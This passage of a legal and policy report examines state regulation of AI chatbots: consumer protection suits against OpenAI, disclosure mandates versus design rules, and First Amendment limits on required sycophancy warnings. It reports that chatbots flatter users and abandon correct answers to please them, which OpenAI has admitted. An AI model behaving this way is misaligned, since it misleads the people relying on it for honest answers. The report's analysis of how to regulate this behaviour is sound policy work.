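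State consumer protection suits avoid some problems that private plaintiffs face. In many states, an attorney general can win by showing that a practice was unfair or likely to mislead people, without proving that a particular user would have heeded a warning. States can also seek remedies for users who lost only money.

A victory against OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer, depending on the claim. If a court found only that OpenAI had exaggerated ChatGPT's safety, the company could comply by changing its advertising or adding a disclaimer. The court could order OpenAI to change the product if it found the chatbot's behavior itself unfair.

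OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders, age-appropriate protections in the model, and ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026) also reports that the company emphasized protecting children. These measures don't address the claim that OpenAI deceived adults. The company also said it wants state policies that apply to the whole industry, and *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it had already supported Adam's Law. OpenAI therefore accepts some design obligations, at least for children.

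### Do notices crowd out stronger rules?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known case against mandatory disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that people seldom read, understand or use the information that laws make companies provide. Legislators keep requiring disclosure because it costs the government little, provokes little opposition and lets them respond to a scandal. A disclosure law can then take the place of a rule that would have worked better.

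In 1964, for example, the Federal Trade Commission decided to require health warnings on cigarette packs and in cigarette advertisements. Congress responded in 1965 by requiring a milder warning on packs only, and for several years it barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements.

Defenders of disclosure reply that it can change how companies behave even if consumers ignore it. American food companies had to list trans fat on their labels from 2006, and many changed their recipes to list less of it. In 2015 the FDA decided that the main source of artificial trans fat was no longer generally recognized as safe. The labels had encouraged companies to develop substitutes, which made the later restriction easier to adopt.

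Requiring chatbot notices didn't prevent California and New York from passing stronger rules later. California enacted SB 243 in October 2025 and Adam's Law 11 months later. New York enacted S9051B 17 months after its companion chatbot law. In each state, the same senator led both efforts, and the later law borrowed part of its definition of a companion chatbot from the earlier one.

A notice law may not lead to stronger rules. Maine enacted a disclosure law in June 2025, but Gluck and Fryc list a 2026 bill there with further requirements as inactive. Washington adopted notices and limits on manipulation together, so a state doesn't need to pass a notice law first. The deaths and lawsuits that drew attention to chatbots may have led to the stronger rules in California and New York, regardless of what those states had done in 2025.

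The Business Council of New York State tried to stop a stronger law by pointing to an existing notice law. Its *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* urged legislators to let that companion law work before adding to it. The legislature passed S9051B anyway, but the signed version leaves out the private lawsuits and punitive damages that the council had criticized.

California comes closer to an example of displacement. In the same session that produced SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept children off companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other specified behavior (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025). He objected that the bill might amount to banning minors from using companion chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) presents that bill and SB 243 as complementary forerunners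 of Adam's Law, so the veto delayed design obligations by about a year. During that time, a general duty to keep a chatbot from posing an unreasonable risk to minors was dropped. It appeared in an earlier draft of Adam's Law but not in the final version (CalMatters, 2026).

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism fits the rules for adults much better than the rules for children. An adult in California who uses a chatbot that nobody would mistake for a person gets a crisis referral if he mentions suicide. Once the company has confirmed his age, neither law protects him from flattery. The same is largely true elsewhere. Legislators may have been satisfied with notices, but they may also be more willing to restrict what companies offer children than what adults choose for themselves.

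Only some disclosures force companies to test and document their products, which defenders cite as a benefit of disclosure. A company can display "This chatbot is AI, not human" without running any tests, but it would have to measure how often its chatbot changes an answer to please the user before publishing that figure. California's audits could also force companies to test, because they must post a summary of the results. But the audits cover child safety in general, and the law doesn't require a published score for sycophancy.

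Legislators can also write a notice law so that it doesn't shield companies from other claims. The duties in SB 243 and Adam's Law add to those in other laws, so a company that displays the required notice can still face a product liability suit. Under a New York bill described by PYMNTS, companies whose chatbots give professional advice could not avoid liability by telling users they are talking to an AI.

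The chatbot bill within the KIDS Act would create a federal standard for disclosures, breaks and mental health safeguards, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. If Congress made that standard override state law, it could replace New York's and California's limits on flattery with rules that don't mention flattery.

### What kind of warning can a state require?

The First Amendment restricts laws that force companies to speak as well as laws that silence them. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a business to disclose simple facts about what it sells. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The US Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that information because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement was reasonably related to preventing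 deception. A state still may not require disclosures that are unjustified or unduly burdensome.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limits of this rule. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own and concerned a controversial subject. It also ruled against a separate notice for unlicensed centers, because the requirement was too burdensome and the state had not shown that it addressed a real problem. But the Court did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings.

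If a warning doesn't qualify under *Zauderer*, the state usually has to show at least that the warning directly advances a substantial public interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. Courts have often blocked health warnings because they went beyond settled facts. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a federal appeals court blocked California from requiring cancer warnings for glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, because most regulators disagreed that it posed a cancer risk. In 2024, another appeals court blocked Texas from making pornography websites post claims about addiction and brain development.

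Colorado's law on social media is a closer comparison. It would have required platforms to show minors information about social media's effects on health and the developing brain, either after they had spent an hour on the platform in a day or when they used it late at night. A federal judge temporarily blocked the law in November 2025, before it took effect. The industry group NetChoice had argued that the law forced platforms to take a position on a disputed scientific question, and the judge concluded that NetChoice would probably win.

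Whether a sycophancy warning survives a court challenge could depend on its wording. Ibrahim and colleagues' short banner told users that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A court would probably treat that as factual, because it concerns the company's own product, OpenAI has admitted to the behavior, and researchers have found it in many models. The longer banner also claimed that such behavior has harmed people's relationships and well-being. That is much easier to dispute, because the clearest evidence comes from chatbots instructed to flatter people. The longer banner also didn't clearly work better, so a state that required it would take on extra legal risk for no known benefit.

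Commercial models differ a great deal in how often they abandon an answer to suit the user, so a company whose model does this relatively rarely could still object that even the short banner misleads its customers. A state could answer this objection by requiring the warning only for chatbots that abandon answers more often than a set rate on a published test, which would also reward companies for improving.

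The size of a required notice can also affect whether courts allow it. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked San Francisco from requiring a health warning that filled a fifth of each soda advertisement, because the evidence suggested that a smaller one would work as well. Courts would probably accept a line under a chat window, but they might not accept a message that interrupted every answer.

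It is unclear whether a state would have to prove that a sycophancy warning works. In 2012 a federal appeals court applied a stricter test and struck down graphic cigarette warnings, partly because the FDA lacked evidence that they would reduce smoking. In 2024 another appeals court upheld a later set under the more lenient *Zauderer* test. Under the stricter test, a state that wanted to reduce sycophancy's influence would have trouble relying on Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, which found that warning banners did not reliably reduce it. The state would have a better chance if it aimed only to inform people, since the banners made participants see the chatbot as slightly less objective.

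A New York bill would require some chatbots to display a warning that they can foster "psychological dependency", according to BillTrack50. That warning would be riskier to defend than the short sycophancy banner, because it isn't clear whether heavy chatbot use causes poor mental health.

### Are design rules easier to defend?

Design rules could be much easier or much harder to defend in court, depending on whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In the *Garcia* case, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech. If courts conclude that it isn't, a state would need only a reasonable basis to regulate flattery, much as it does to regulate car brakes.

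If chatbot replies are protected speech, New York's ban would be hard to defend in court. An official has to read what a chatbot wrote to decide whether it was flattery, so the rule depends on content, and courts normally uphold such rules only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling need. The Supreme Court applied that test in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It found that the psychological studies showed correlations and small effects but did not prove that the games caused minors to act aggressively.

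Evidence about sycophancy is better in one respect, because researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots and can therefore identify causes. But the main experiments in this report tested adults or college students, and most measured attitudes or intentions immediately afterwards. New York would be defending a law about children mainly with evidence about adults. Companies could also argue that the missing definition makes the ban too vague to obey.

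Under Colorado's social media ruling and *Brown*, a factual notice is easier to defend in court than a ban on flattery, even if it protects people less. So lawmakers might choose notices because they expect the courts to accept them, not only because notices are cheap.

Rules that don't depend on the content of a reply are easier to defend in court. California's limits on memory settings and session times for children apply whatever the chatbot writes, so even if a court treated them as limits on speech, it would probably use a less demanding test. In 2025 a federal appeals court mostly declined to block California's restrictions on personalized social media feeds for minors, although it blocked a rule about displaying like counts.

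Mandatory risk assessments are less certain to survive in court because companies have to write them. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked a California law that required online businesses to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. It reasoned that the state was making companies give opinions about content and act as its censors. California could respond that Adam's Law requires companies to assess how their own product behaves, not to judge other people's speech. That argument would be stronger for a measurement, such as how often the chatbot reverses its advice after learning what the user wants, than for a prediction that its words will cause a child severe emotional harm.
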